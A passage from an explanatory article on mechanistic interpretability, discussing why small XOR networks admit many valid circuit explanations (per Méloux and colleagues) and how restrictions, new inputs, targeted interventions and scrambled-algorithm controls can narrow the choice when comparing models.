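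As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. The true number of readings is higher because the circuit search skipped the denser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement.

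Many of the readings exist because one can choose different cutoffs between a neuron's "off" and "on" activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5.

Some of the algorithms counted separately are also very similar. For one network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect placements for four. One formula is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". Their placements use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. The other two formulas are related in the same way, but each includes a redundant check. Ignoring the reversed values, the four formulas are one algorithm with and without that check. The interchange test still ruled out the other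 52 formulas.

As with role tests for heads, a passing score is weaker evidence in a larger model because there are more places to look for a match. The score can still be informative if researchers test both models against the same list of rival algorithms. By this measure, two models that both pass for algorithms A and B and fail for C and D are more alike than two models where one passes only for A and the other only for B.

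### Ways to narrow the choice

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a model, several explanations may work equally well. This is reasonable for a single model, but it doesn't help establish that two models use the same mechanism. If each model fits several algorithms, finding one that fits both doesn't show that they work in the same way.

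They also consider preferring the simplest explanation, but report that sparsity couldn't single one out in their networks. A more promising approach is to restrict how variables can correspond to activations. Full causal abstraction requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states, whereas IIA doesn't. For the neuron above, this requirement would favour a variable with three values (the number of inputs that are 1) over either gate, because each gate ignores a difference that later neurons could use. A language model will rarely satisfy such a strict requirement.

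Milder restrictions can instead reject a model that does implement the algorithm. If each variable had to lie along a single direction, a network that stores numbers on a circle would fail even if it used them exactly as the algorithm does. Researchers should at least apply the same restriction to both models and choose it before seeing the results.

New inputs help when rival explanations predict different answers for them. XOR has only four possible inputs, so Méloux and colleagues had almost nothing new to test. Real tasks should leave less room for ambiguity, but their results on this are mixed. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. In a larger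 network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

To tell two explanations apart, it is usually more efficient to look for an intervention on which they disagree than to add thousands of random pairs, which would mainly make the score more precise. The absolute-value test used such an intervention for the group networks, and sources with equal tens digits provide one for number comparison.

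Comparing models of different sizes also requires a control, because the search is larger in a larger model. Researchers could run the same search for a scrambled algorithm, in which *T* takes a random value for each prompt, and score it on prompts that the search didn't use. If the scrambled algorithm reaches an IIA of 0.55 in the small model and 0.80 in the large one, then an IIA of 0.85 for the real algorithm is good evidence for it in the small model but weak evidence in the large one.
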